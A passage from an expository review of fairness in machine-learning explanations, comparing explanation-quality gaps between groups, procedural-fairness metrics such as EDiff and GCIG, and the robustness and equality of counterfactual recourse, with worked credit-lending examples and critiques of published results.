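| Adversarial debiasing | 0.0016 ± 0.0005 | 0.0146 ± 0.0277 | 0.0005 ± 0.0001 |
| UEF | 0.0006 ± 0.0005 | 0.0034 ± 0.0030 | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 |

UEF had the lowest score on all three data sets. But it had an advantage, because the published algorithm chooses among UEF's candidates by their scores on the test data, including MESD. On the reoffending data, the standard deviations for three of the other methods are nearly twice the averages, so a single split of the data must account for most of each average.

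Reductions gave the most equal approval rates on the income and German data but had the highest MESD on all three data sets, so equal approval rates evidently don't guarantee equally stable explanations.

MESD scores are comparable only between tests with the same settings. On the income data, the score rose from about 0.001 to 0.006 as the noise increased from 0.01 to 0.5, and it was higher with SHAP alone than with SHAP and LIME combined.

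### Where does a gap come from?

In most of these experiments, it is unclear whether a gap comes from the explanation method, the model or the data. Suppose neither the model nor the explanation method uses the protected attribute. Two people with identical features then get explanations of the same quality, apart from random variation between runs. If the quality score doesn't depend on the true outcome either, the gap between groups is

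$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid A=1]=\int q(x)\,\big(p_0(x)-p_1(x)\big)\,dx$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ describe how each group's features are distributed. A gap therefore requires both that quality varies between inputs and that the groups have different features.

The function $\max(0,x)$ shows how this can happen with a correct explanation. Suppose everyone in one group has $x=1$ and everyone in the other has $x=0.01$. The gradient is exactly right for all of them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never changes the gradient for the first group, but for the second it pushes $x$ below zero 46% of the time, and the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The stability scores are 1 and 0.77, so GESD is 0.23. The model applies the same function to both groups, but their scores differ because the second group is closer to the point where the slope changes.

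The explanation method is at fault if explanations are worse for one group because the method describes the model badly in places where that group is common. Popoola and Sheppard expect this to affect minorities in particular, because models have less data about them and LIME's linear approximation is poor wherever the model's boundary between approval and refusal is strongly curved. The income data show that the larger group can also be the one in the region where the model is hard to approximate.

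Balagopalan and colleagues tested the role of the data by reducing the intensive care data to ten features that revealed almost nothing about patients' sex. The gaps in matching decisions fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, as the formula predicts. Gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees, but the black box now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, roughly 60 people in the test set, which is too few to measure AUC reliably for each sex.

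An auditor can similarly narrow down the cause by comparing men and women with similar features and similar predicted probabilities, which removes most of the effect of the data. If a gap remains, the model or the explanation method probably uses sex or something closely related to it. Explaining the same model with a different method then helps to show which of the two does.

A gap can cause harm whatever its source, as it does when the doctor in the opening example misdiagnoses women. But a small gap doesn't show that the explanations are good. A method that gave every input the same explanation would have a GESD and an MESD of zero. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, MAPLE had the fewest significant gaps but was the only method whose explanations often changed noticeably between runs, for both groups. Auditors should therefore report the quality of explanations for each group alongside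 the gap. Where equal fidelity would make explanations worse for everyone, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the explanation model with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group.

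## Does a model give the same reasons for similar people in different groups?

Explanations can be equally accurate and stable for two groups and still show that the model judges them on different grounds. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that even if a lender approves both groups at the same rate, judging them on different grounds is disparate treatment, which the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits. The grounds also affect what people do next. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explanation Difference* that if debt counts more heavily against women, women have more reason than men to avoid it.

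ΔREF, ΔVEF, GESD and MESD compare how good or how stable each group's explanations are. The measures below compare the content of the explanations to test whether the model is procedurally fair. They all rely on the explanations being faithful, since otherwise a difference could come from the explanation method rather than the model.

### A definition and five axioms

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard define fair explanations by a condition they call conditional invariance:

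$$P\big(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=a\big)=P\big(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=b\big)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ is the protected attribute, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the relevant features, which are all features except the protected attribute and its proxies. Among applicants with the same relevant features, every explanation must be equally common in both groups.

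Whether a model passes depends on which features count as relevant. Take the bank that approves everyone from the north of the city, where 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live. Suppose these shares are the same at every income. If only income counts as relevant, the test compares applicants with equal incomes. Marginal SHAP gives postcode a value of +0.5 for 80% of those in group 0 but only 20% of those in group 1, so the bank fails. If postcode also counts as relevant, the test compares applicants with the same income and postcode. They all get the same explanation, so the bank passes.

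*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, Equal Treatment, which requires Shapley values to be independent of group without conditioning on the relevant features. Because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, the two groups must also have the same distribution of predictions. A bank that used only income would fail this criterion wherever the groups' incomes differ.

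Popoola and Sheppard also propose five axioms for a fair explanation system:

1. Process consistency: similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
2. Counterfactual stability: a person's explanation stays about the same if only the protected attribute changes.
3. Distributional parity: explanations have about the same distribution in each group.
4. Actionability symmetry: acting on an explanation costs each group about the same on average.
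5. Epistemic accessibility: people in every group can understand, contest and use their explanations. **No existing metric measures this.**

They present the axioms as drawn from the definition, but the axioms don't fully match it. A bank that uses only income satisfies the definition but violates the third axiom if average incomes differ between groups. The postcode bank satisfies the second axiom, because changing race alone changes nothing, but it violates the definition if postcode is irrelevant.

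### Comparing matched people

One way to test procedural fairness is to find similar people in the two groups and compare their explanations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, do this with a measure called $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$. A program picks 50 random people from one group and finds the most similar person to each in the other group. It then does the same in the opposite direction, which gives two sets of 100 people. After explaining everyone's prediction with SHAP, it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of explanations:

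$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(e,e')]+\mathbb{E}[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(e,g)]$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are explanations from the first set, $g$ and $g'$ are from the second, and $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical explanations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The discrepancy is zero if explanations from different sets are as similar as explanations from the same set.

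The program then reshuffles the people between the two sets many times. $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ is the p-value, the share of reshuffles with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. A high value is good, and Wang and colleagues call a model unfair if the value is 0.05 or below. Popoola and Sheppard's survey instead defines $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ as the discrepancy itself, so a low value is good.

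Wang and colleagues tested the measure on eight real data sets and one synthetic one. For each, they trained one neural network to be fair, using only features with little correlation to the protected attribute. They built another to be unfair, so that the protected attribute pushed decisions in opposite directions for the two groups. The unfair models scored at most 0.012. The fair models scored at least 0.94 on every data set except German credit, where the fair model scored 0.525. The German test set has only 200 people, too few to form 100 close pairs. Searching all 1,000 people for matches raised the score to 0.708, and Wang and colleagues recommend searching at least that many.

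The scores near 1 suggest that the test is lenient. If the two sets were independent random samples from one population, the p-value would average about 0.5. Here it is close to 1 because nearly everyone has a close match in the other set, which makes the actual split more even than almost any random reshuffle. A model could treat the groups moderately differently and still get a p-value above 0.05.

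The fairness of a model's reasons did not always match the fairness of its outcomes. An ordinary network trained on the reoffending data scored 0.619 for its reasons, which counts as fair, but its rates of predicted reoffending differed by 23.9 percentage points between racial groups. The unfair model on the German data scored 0.000, but its gap in equal opportunity was only 6.3 points.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of unfair treatment by running the same test on each feature's attributions separately. In the income data, the test flagged sex and relationship status in all ten runs. Relationship status includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it is a proxy for sex. They tried two repairs, one of which was to retrain the model without the flagged features. Both repairs made the reasons and the outcomes more equal, and they describe the resulting loss in performance as slight.

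### Flipping the protected attribute

Matched people are never exactly alike. Germino and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each person with a copy that differs only in the protected attribute. Their measure, Explanation Difference or EDiff, adds up the changes in the attributions $\phi$ and averages over $n$ people:

$$\text{EDiff}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\phi(x_i\mid A=0)-\phi(x_i\mid A=1)\big\|_1$$

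For the second bank in the earlier example, which approves people with probability $0.2+0.5z+0.3a$, flipping race changes race's marginal SHAP value from −0.15 to +0.15, so EDiff is 0.30. For the bank that uses only postcode, EDiff is 0 with marginal SHAP but 0.60 with conditional SHAP, even though flipping race doesn't change the decision. An auditor who reports EDiff therefore has to say which version of SHAP they used.

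Germino and colleagues trained neural networks to minimise the sum of a term for predictive performance, a term for the gap in approval rates, and EDiff. They calculated EDiff with FastSHAP, a network that learns to estimate SHAP values in one step. The table shows average ranks among nine training methods on nine data sets, where 1 is best.

| Training | Accuracy | Equal approval rates | $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ | EDiff |
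|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 3.34 | 6.59 | 4.72 | 6.05 |
| Reductions | 5.15 | 3.91 | 4.57 | 6.96 |
| EDiff only | 7.19 | 3.67 | 6.53 | 2.49 |
| All three terms | 5.20 | 3.92 | 4.02 | 3.21 |

Training with all three terms matched the reductions method on accuracy and approval rates and did much better on EDiff. It was less accurate than training for performance alone, but the ranks don't show by how many points. Training for EDiff alone gave poor accuracy, which isn't surprising, because a model that gives everyone the same score has an EDiff of zero. It also ranked second to last on $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$, although both measures are supposed to detect different treatment of similar people.

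One of their examples shows that a model can treat groups unequally even when it predicts nearly equal outcomes for them. Two models predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, and in each the predicted pass rates for men and women differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. EDiff was 0.03 for the model trained with all three terms and 0.43 for the one trained by adversarial debiasing. The second model had equalised the pass rates partly by lowering its predictions for men because of their sex.

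### Comparing whole groups

Equalized explainability, which Wang and Wu proposed in 2024, involves no pairs. As Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes it, the attributions of the two groups, $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_0$, must have nearly the same distribution:

$$W_p\big(\{\phi(x):x\in\mathcal{D}_1\},\{\phi(x):x\in\mathcal{D}_0\}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ measures how far the attributions of one group must move to match those of the other. Suppose a bank's score is the applicant's income rating, and ratings average 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, with the same spread. Every attribution in group 1 would have to move by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2, even though any two people with the same income get the same explanation.

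According to the survey, Wang and Wu reduce the distance by modifying the training data without retraining the model. If so, their method makes the explanations more equal without changing how the model treats people. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* compares the groups' average attributions and shows that these can differ even when a model is fair. It also introduces a penalty for such differences, which acts on the model during training and tended to preserve accuracy.

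### Explaining one person from two baselines

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) keeps the person fixed and changes the baseline instead. Its method, Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), uses the average features $b_{y,g}$ of people in group $g$ with true outcome $y$ as baselines. For an applicant who repaid, it computes Integrated Gradients once from the average repayer in group 0 and once from the average repayer in group 1. It then scales both attributions to the same length and measures the distance between them. A large distance is supposed to mean that the model's reasoning depends on the group.

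A linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$, shows what GCIG responds to. Leaving out the scaling for now, Integrated Gradients from baseline $b$ gives feature $j$ the attribution $w_j(x_j-b_j)$. The difference between the two attributions is

$$w_j(x_j-b_{y,0,j})-w_j(x_j-b_{y,1,j})=w_j\,(b_{y,1,j}-b_{y,0,j})$$

The applicant's own value $x_j$ cancels out, leaving the weight times the difference between the group averages, which is the same for every applicant with that outcome. If repayers' income ratings average 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and the weight is 1, an applicant at 0.7 gets an attribution of 0.1 when compared with group 0 and 0.3 when compared with group 1. An applicant at 0.5 gets −0.1 and 0.1. The difference is 0.2 for both, although the model doesn't take group as an input and gives income the same weight for everyone.

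GCIG therefore penalises relevant features whenever the group averages differ. Suppose defaulters' income ratings average 0.3 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1, and repayers' ratings average 0.3 higher than defaulters' in both groups. Income is then equally informative about each group, but the penalty still pushes its weight down. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard say that GCIG targets features that lack a "legitimate predictive justification", which is wrong in this case.

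The survey also equates the loss with $\|w\odot(b_{y,1}-b_{y,0})\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared differences, but this is correct only without the scaling. In a model that uses income alone, scaling turns every attribution into 1 or −1. The applicant at 0.7 then shows no disparity and the one at 0.5 shows the largest possible, whatever the size of the weight. With several features, the scaled loss usually still discourages the model from relying on features whose averages differ between the groups. For example, if the model also uses a repayment history rating with a weight of 1 and an average of 0.5 in both groups, halving the weight on income reduces the distance between the scaled attributions from 0.46 to 0.30 for an applicant with an income of 0.7 and a rating of 0.8.

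Two months later, Popoola and Sheppard themselves criticised group-specific baselines in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* They compare two people with incomes of \$60,000 and \$62,000, whose groups average \$50,000 and \$55,000. If each person's baseline is their own group's average, the attributions are proportional to 10 and 7. With a shared baseline of \$50,000, they are proportional to 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference in income. Popoola and Sheppard call the extra term from separate baselines spurious, because it depends on the groups' averages and not on discrimination by the model. For a linear model, GCIG consists entirely of this term, because it compares each person with herself.

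In the experiments with GCIG, FairX is the combination of GCIG and a penalty for violating equalized odds, both added to the training of a neural network. F1 measures predictive performance from 0 to 1, combining the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for FairX.

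| Data | F1 | Equalized odds gap | GCIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.190 → 0.066 |
| Reoffending | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.193 → 0.034 |
| Income | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.191 → 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.169 → 0.057 |

GCIG fell by 65% to 82% with almost no drop in F1. Across 140 trained models, the gap in equalized odds explained only about 6% of the variation in GCIG, so a developer can't rely on equalizing error rates to lower it.

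The reoffending figures need checking. In a second experiment on the same data, the network trained without a fairness penalty had a GCIG of 0.030, not 0.193. That is lower than FairX's 0.034 in the table, and in that experiment FairX reduced it only to 0.023. Popoola and Sheppard don't explain the discrepancy. An F1 of 0.967 is also suspiciously high for predicting reoffending, and may mean that one of the features reveals the outcome.

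### Who decides what is relevant?

The next table shows the four measures for the two banks from the earlier example and for the bank that uses only income. EDiff and the Wasserstein distance, which counts the total change in attributions, use marginal SHAP. GCIG is the unscaled length of the difference, assuming the group averages are the same for repayers and defaulters.

| What the model uses | Matched pairs ($\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$) | EDiff | Wasserstein distance | GCIG |
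|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | No difference | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Postcode and race | Difference | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Income | No difference | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Most people would object more to the postcode model than to the income model, but both pass the matching and flipping measures and fail the other two. To tell them apart, someone has to decide that income is relevant to credit and postcode isn't.

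*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* builds this decision into the test. Popoola and Sheppard match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same true outcome and similar financial features, then explain the model's predictions for both using the same baseline. A financial feature must reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use, and not be a strong proxy for group membership. If income counts as a financial feature and postcode doesn't, an applicant from the north may be matched with someone from the south, and the postcode model fails because their attributions differ, while the income model passes.

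Drawing up the list is still difficult, because income can be correlated with race or sex, and the criteria include no limit on how strong a proxy can be. When Wang and colleagues chose features for their fair models, they allowed correlations of up to 0.10 with the protected attribute, but doubled the limit on two data sets where the features were too highly correlated. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) instead asked the public which features are fair to use. Wang and colleagues object that such surveys are expensive and that their results may vary between populations. Their own measure still involves a choice about which features are relevant, because matching people on every feature treats all of them as relevant.

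### Can different reasons be fair?

EDiff has the same weakness as the simplified test of counterfactual fairness that changes only the protected attribute. If a model never receives that attribute, flipping it changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on proxies. Germino and colleagues hold the other features constant so that any difference must come from the protected attribute. If an auditor has no causal model to recompute the other features, matching real people on a list of relevant features is more practical.

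Giving everyone the same reasons can also be unfair. In Kusner and colleagues' example, a car insurer has to take race into account to avoid overcharging one racial group. Doing so worsens its EDiff score, while an insurer that sets prices by car colour alone gets a perfect score of 0. The problem arises whenever the same fact means different things in different groups. Suppose that women usually have gaps in employment because of childcare and men because they lost a job, and that only losing a job predicts default. A model that gives the gap the same weight for everyone would refuse loans to women who would have repaid.

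Germino and colleagues accept that a model may need to treat groups somewhat differently to correct for social biases, and they aim for the smallest difference that achieves fair results. They therefore combine EDiff with a measure of outcomes instead of requiring EDiff to be zero. Better data can sometimes remove the need for different treatment. If the bank asks applicants why they stopped working, it can give a lost job the same weight for men and women.

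## Are counterfactual explanations stable, and do they ask the same of every group?

A counterfactual explanation is a form of advice. If it is wrong, a refused applicant may spend a year raising her income and then be refused again, whereas a wrong attribution leaves her misunderstanding the bank's decision. Measures such as infidelity can't detect wrong counterfactuals because they need an importance score for each feature, which a counterfactual doesn't provide.

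Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features she can act on, such as income but not age. Advice is valid if the model approves the applicant once she has carried it out, and a method's validity is the share of people for whom its advice works. Distance is how far the recommended values are from her present ones. Recourse cost is the effort of getting there. Many researchers simply use distance for it, but Ustun and colleagues propose a measure based on percentiles:

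$$\text{cost}=\max_j\,\big|Q_j(x_j+a_j)-Q_j(x_j)\big|$$

Here $a_j$ is the change in feature $j$, and $Q_j$ gives the share of the population at or below a given value of that feature. A cost of 0.25 means she has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for example from the median income to the 75th percentile.

If we measure the change required by straight-line distance, the refused applicant at (0.5, 0.5) must move 0.29 to reach her nearest approved point, about (0.71, 0.71). An applicant with the same ratings who can't change her repayment history must move 0.5.

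### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

The nearest approved point lies exactly on the bank's cut-off. If the applicant reaches it but her repayment rating then slips by 0.01, her score is 0.49 and the bank refuses her again.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that the advice requiring the least effort from an applicant generally fails for some people almost identical to her. If it worked for everyone within some small distance of her, a slightly smaller change would also work for her and take less effort. The proof assumes that anyone who can make a change can also make part of it. This isn't true of yes-or-no features such as having a guarantor, so advice that relies on them may happen to work for everyone close to the applicant.

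They also used five data sets to search for the smallest change in a person's data that would make the advice fail, and found that it was between 0.01 and 0.000001 standard deviations. For age in the census data, that is between seven weeks and seven minutes.

A bank can add a safety margin. If a linear model approves everyone with $w\cdot x\ge b$, then advice that works for anyone within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the applicant is the same as ordinary advice for a stricter model:

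$$w\cdot x\ \ge\ b+\varepsilon\,\|w\|$$

The bank in the example multiplies ratings, so this formula doesn't apply exactly, but the effect is similar. A margin of 0.05 raises both target ratings from 0.71 to 0.74 and the distance to them from 0.29 to 0.34. The applicant who can't change her repayment history can't get any margin, because even the highest income rating gives her a score of exactly 0.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that a model can offer everyone recourse without offering anyone robust recourse.

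The margin means the applicant has to do more than the model strictly requires. The bank could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice, but if her working hours have been cut in the meantime, it may be lending to someone who can't repay. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest sharing the burden by training the model to rely less on features people can't change and to behave almost linearly near each person. This made robust advice available to more people. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five data sets and didn't fall on the other three.

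Advice can also be unstable across applicants, with two similar people getting very different recommendations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that several common search methods can be manipulated, and calls for methods whose advice doesn't change drastically when the input changes slightly. Some differences in advice are harmless. Suppose a bank rates income and repayment history, and approves anyone with at least 0.8 on either. An applicant at (0.51, 0.50) should raise her income and one at (0.50, 0.51) should improve her repayment history, but both need an increase of 0.29. When the size of a change is measured as a distance, the smallest changes that would get two applicants approved can differ in size by at most 0.01 if the applicants are 0.01 apart, because either could first move to the other's position and then follow her advice. If the sizes differ by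 much more, the search has missed a smaller change, or the applicants can't act on the same features.

### Advice that outlives the model

Banks retrain their models, so an applicant may carry out advice from one model and be judged by the next. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, developed a method called ROAR that prepares for this. It looks for the point $c$ that does best under the worst change $\delta$ to the model's weights, within a set limit:

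$$\min_{c}\ \max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(c),1\big)+\lambda\,d(x,c)$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the changed model would refuse $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance matters.

"Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse" tests advice generated for one logistic regression against a second one trained on different data. The second data set was a corrected version of the German credit records, small-business loans from a different period, or records of students from a different school. The table compares ROAR with the gradient search described earlier and with Ustun and colleagues' method. Cost is the sum of the changes in all features.

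| Data | Method | Cost | Valid for first model | Valid for second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gradient search | 1.02 | 100% | 54% |
| German credit | Ustun and colleagues | 0.85 | 100% | 53% |
| German credit | ROAR | 3.13 | 100% | 94% |
| Business loans | Gradient search | 3.57 | 100% | 31% |
| Business loans | Ustun and colleagues | 1.50 | 100% | 16% |
| Business loans | ROAR | 3.14 | 99% | 98% |
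| Students | Gradient search | 8.37 | 98% | 29% |
| Students | Ustun and colleagues | 5.29 | 100% | 43% |
| Students | ROAR | 10.88 | 100% | 67% |

Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR doesn't substantially increase costs, but its advice has two to four times the cost of the lowest-cost advice. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the dataset. Dividing cost by validity gives a rough estimate of the effort per success. For business loans, it is 9.4 with the lowest-cost advice and 3.2 with ROAR. For German credit, it is 1.6 with the lowest-cost advice and 3.3 with ROAR, so an applicant who could easily try again might prefer the lowest-cost advice, though someone with only one chance probably wouldn't.

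Recommending larger changes doesn't guarantee robustness either. On the business loan data, the gradient search recommended larger changes than ROAR did, but less than a third of its recommendations remained valid.

ROAR is weaker on neural networks, where it relies on LIME's linear approximation. On the German credit dataset, 22% of its advice failed even for the original network. *RecourseBench* (2026), which tried to reproduce published results on recourse, came within 15% of the original figure for 36 of ROAR's 72 measurements. The validity figures were usually close to the originals, but the figures for one of the two cost measures often weren't.

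People also carry out advice imperfectly. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's advice still works despite such errors, but requires changes up to 30 times as large as those recommended by the paper's own method. For a neural network, the average recommended change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data. Nobody could make a change that large, though almost any model would approve someone who did.

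More recent methods seek guarantees for a narrower set of models. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) cites work by Turbal and colleagues on advice that provably holds for models of similar accuracy. Such a proof doesn't apply if the economy changes and the bank's next model falls outside the set.

### Comparing recourse costs between groups

The usual test for the equal costs that Popoola and Sheppard's axioms require compares the groups' average costs among refused applicants:

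$$\Delta=\big|\mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid \text{refused},A=0]-\mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid \text{refused},A=1]\big|$$

where $r(x)$ is the cost of the cheapest change that gets person $x$ approved.

Ustun and colleagues showed that leaving a group out of the training data can make it harder for members of that group to reverse a denial. They trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35. Both models approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median difficulty of reversing a denial was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The difference between the models was smaller at other ages.

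They also found that the difficulty of changing the model's decision can differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model ignores sex. In one example, a woman and a man both want to repay over 36 months. If each also gets a telephone, the woman has to cut her loan from \$7,432 to \$912 and repay it in 7 months, while the man can cut his from \$15,857 to \$3,684 and take 21 months. People with similar predicted risk can differ in what they can change, and here the man could gain more by asking for less because he had asked for twice as much. This helps explain a difference that looks unfair.

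Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, tried to close the gap by training support vector machines, a type of classifier, with a penalty on $\Delta$, using distance as the cost. They explain that changing only the advice wouldn't work, because a bank would have to recommend unnecessarily large changes to some people, who could simply make smaller ones. With linear models, the penalty reduced the gap by 52% to 90% on the training data but by only 0% to 29% on new data. With curved boundaries, it reduced the gap by 23% to 55% on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

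Equalising recourse once may not keep the advice stable. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates this method over time and reports a run in which people at first had to raise one feature to get approved. By step 15 they had to lower both, so anyone still following the original advice was moving in the wrong direction.

### Equal approval rates and unequal recourse

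von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a perfectly accurate model approves exactly half of each group. Income is measured relative to the cut-off, so the model approves everyone above 0. Both groups have an average income of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The model satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. The average refused applicant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ short of the cut-off in the first group and 1.60 short in the second, so members of the second group need twice the raise.

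The model is even counterfactually fair. If changing someone's group only doubles or halves her distance from 0, she stays on the same side of the cut-off and the decision doesn't change, but the cost of reversing it does. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore propose a test for individuals as well as groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{ind}}=\max_{x,\,a'}\big|r(x)-r(x_{a'})\big|$$

Here $x_{a'}$ is the same person recomputed as a member of group $a'$, as in the test of counterfactual fairness.

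They also calculate $r$ differently, because changing one feature often changes others. Suppose that each point of extra income improves the applicant's repayment rating by half a point, because she can pay her bills on time. Raising her income rating by 0.28 then brings her to (0.78, 0.64) and gets her approved. If people in another group have to spend the extra income on supporting relatives, their repayment ratings don't improve, so they need the full income increase of 0.5. Plain distance is the same for both applicants.

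In a simulation where some features influenced others, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared four support vector machines.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Gap in causal cost | $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' penalty | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features that group doesn't influence | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
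| The same, plus background factors | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

The last classifier treats every individual alike and is as accurate as the first, yet it has the largest gap in causal cost between groups. It also needs the true background factors, such as a person's underlying ability, which a real bank could only estimate. Gupta and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy far more here than in their own experiments.

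On census data, von Kügelgen and colleagues recomputed 80 people's data as if they belonged to other groups. The largest difference involved an older woman who wasn't a US national and was advised to work 92 hours a week instead of 25. Recomputed as an older man with US nationality, she would instead have needed a professional degree and a private-sector job. The paper measures these changes as 67.0 and 5.5, but these are raw distances in which one more hour of work a week counts as much as one more level of education. The advice does differ, but the difference in distance could shrink or even reverse with more realistic units.

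### Do fairer decisions make recourse fairer?

An average over refused applicants leaves out how many people the bank refuses. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, therefore multiply the average cost by the refusal rate. If recourse costs 0.3 in both groups but the bank refuses 60% of one and 20% of the other, the burdens are 0.18 and 0.06. Their main measure, social burden, counts only people who would have repaid:

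$$B_s=\mathbb{E}[r(x)\mid \text{refused},Y=1,A=s]\;P(\text{refused}\mid Y=1,A=s)$$

These people shouldn't have to change anything, since the mistake was the model's.

Barrainkua and colleagues report that equalising approval rates among qualified people can increase this burden. On the census data, with one search method, a standard correction for equal opportunity between the sexes raised the worst-off group's burden from 4.7 to 24.5. But the corrected model's lowest approval rate was 0.00, with no gap between the sexes, so it had achieved equality by approving almost nobody. The result shows the risk of measuring only gaps, but it is weak evidence about corrections that work properly.

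Their own method repeatedly retrains the model, giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse would be difficult. It doesn't require group labels. In the comparison by race with the same search method, the highest burden fell from 4.6 to 3.0, but the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, even though retraining left every group better off.

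In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) compared 3,357 counterfactuals on five data sets. Reweighting the training data generally made approval rates more equal, but it raised the average gap in distance against the disadvantaged group from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both gaps are tiny, since distance runs from 0 to 1. The samples were also small, with at most 50 refused people per group, and random variation tends to push the measure above zero because it counts gaps in only one direction.

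They recommend another correction, which resamples people near the cut-off. On the census data, it brought women's approval rate to between 92% and 112% of men's. But among people who really had high incomes, it approved women 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as men, which violates equal opportunity.

One measure of burden is how far the recommended point lies beyond the cut-off. A greater distance also protects the advice against small changes, so a group with a higher "burden" on this measure may simply be getting more stable advice.

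### Explanation, model or world?

Cavus and Yardimci found clearer differences between search methods than between types of model. A method that copied the nearest approved person in the training data put disadvantaged groups at a significant disadvantage, while one that could construct new combinations of features produced almost no gap in distance between groups. When the gap depends on the search method, part of it comes from the explanation method. For linear models, an auditor can remove that part with Ustun and colleagues' program, which either finds the smallest change that would get a person approved, among the values it considers, or proves that no such change exists.

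The two applicants at (0.5, 0.5) would still have costs of 0.29 and 0.5. If a program told both to improve their repayment history, the advice would be useless to one of them, and the explanation would be at fault. But correcting the advice wouldn't lower that applicant's cost. The bank might be able to lower it, because it chose to use repayment history and decided how far back to look. In one credit model, Ustun and colleagues traced missing recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people could eventually recover from one.

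But the applicant may be unable to improve her history because no lender will give her a first loan. Suppose all refused applicants have ratings of (0.5, 0.5), and this obstacle affects 60% of them in one group and 20% in another. The average change needed for approval is then 0.42 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, although the explanations are correct and the model treats applicants with the same ratings the same way. An audit based on distance alone would miss this gap.

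Changing the model can't always solve such a problem. In the example with unequal spreads of income, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that only a model that approved everyone or no one would make recourse perfectly equal. They consider a subsidy instead, which somebody would have to pay for. Giving 1.5 to everyone in the second group who is more than 1.5 below the cut-off leaves every decision unchanged but reduces that group's average shortfall from 1.60 to 0.92, close to the other group's 0.80.

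## How are explanations of language models tested?

A bank that assesses loan applications with a language model can ask the model to write out the reasons for each decision. Most of the tests described so far don't work on such an explanation. They change the input slightly, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and deleting words can leave text that no applicant would write. The tests also need a number for each feature, which written reasons, like counterfactual explanations, don't provide. Researchers can compute attributions for single words, as in the study of hate speech detection, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) concludes that gradient methods are nearly impossible to use on large language models because of the models' size and because companies often keep them private.

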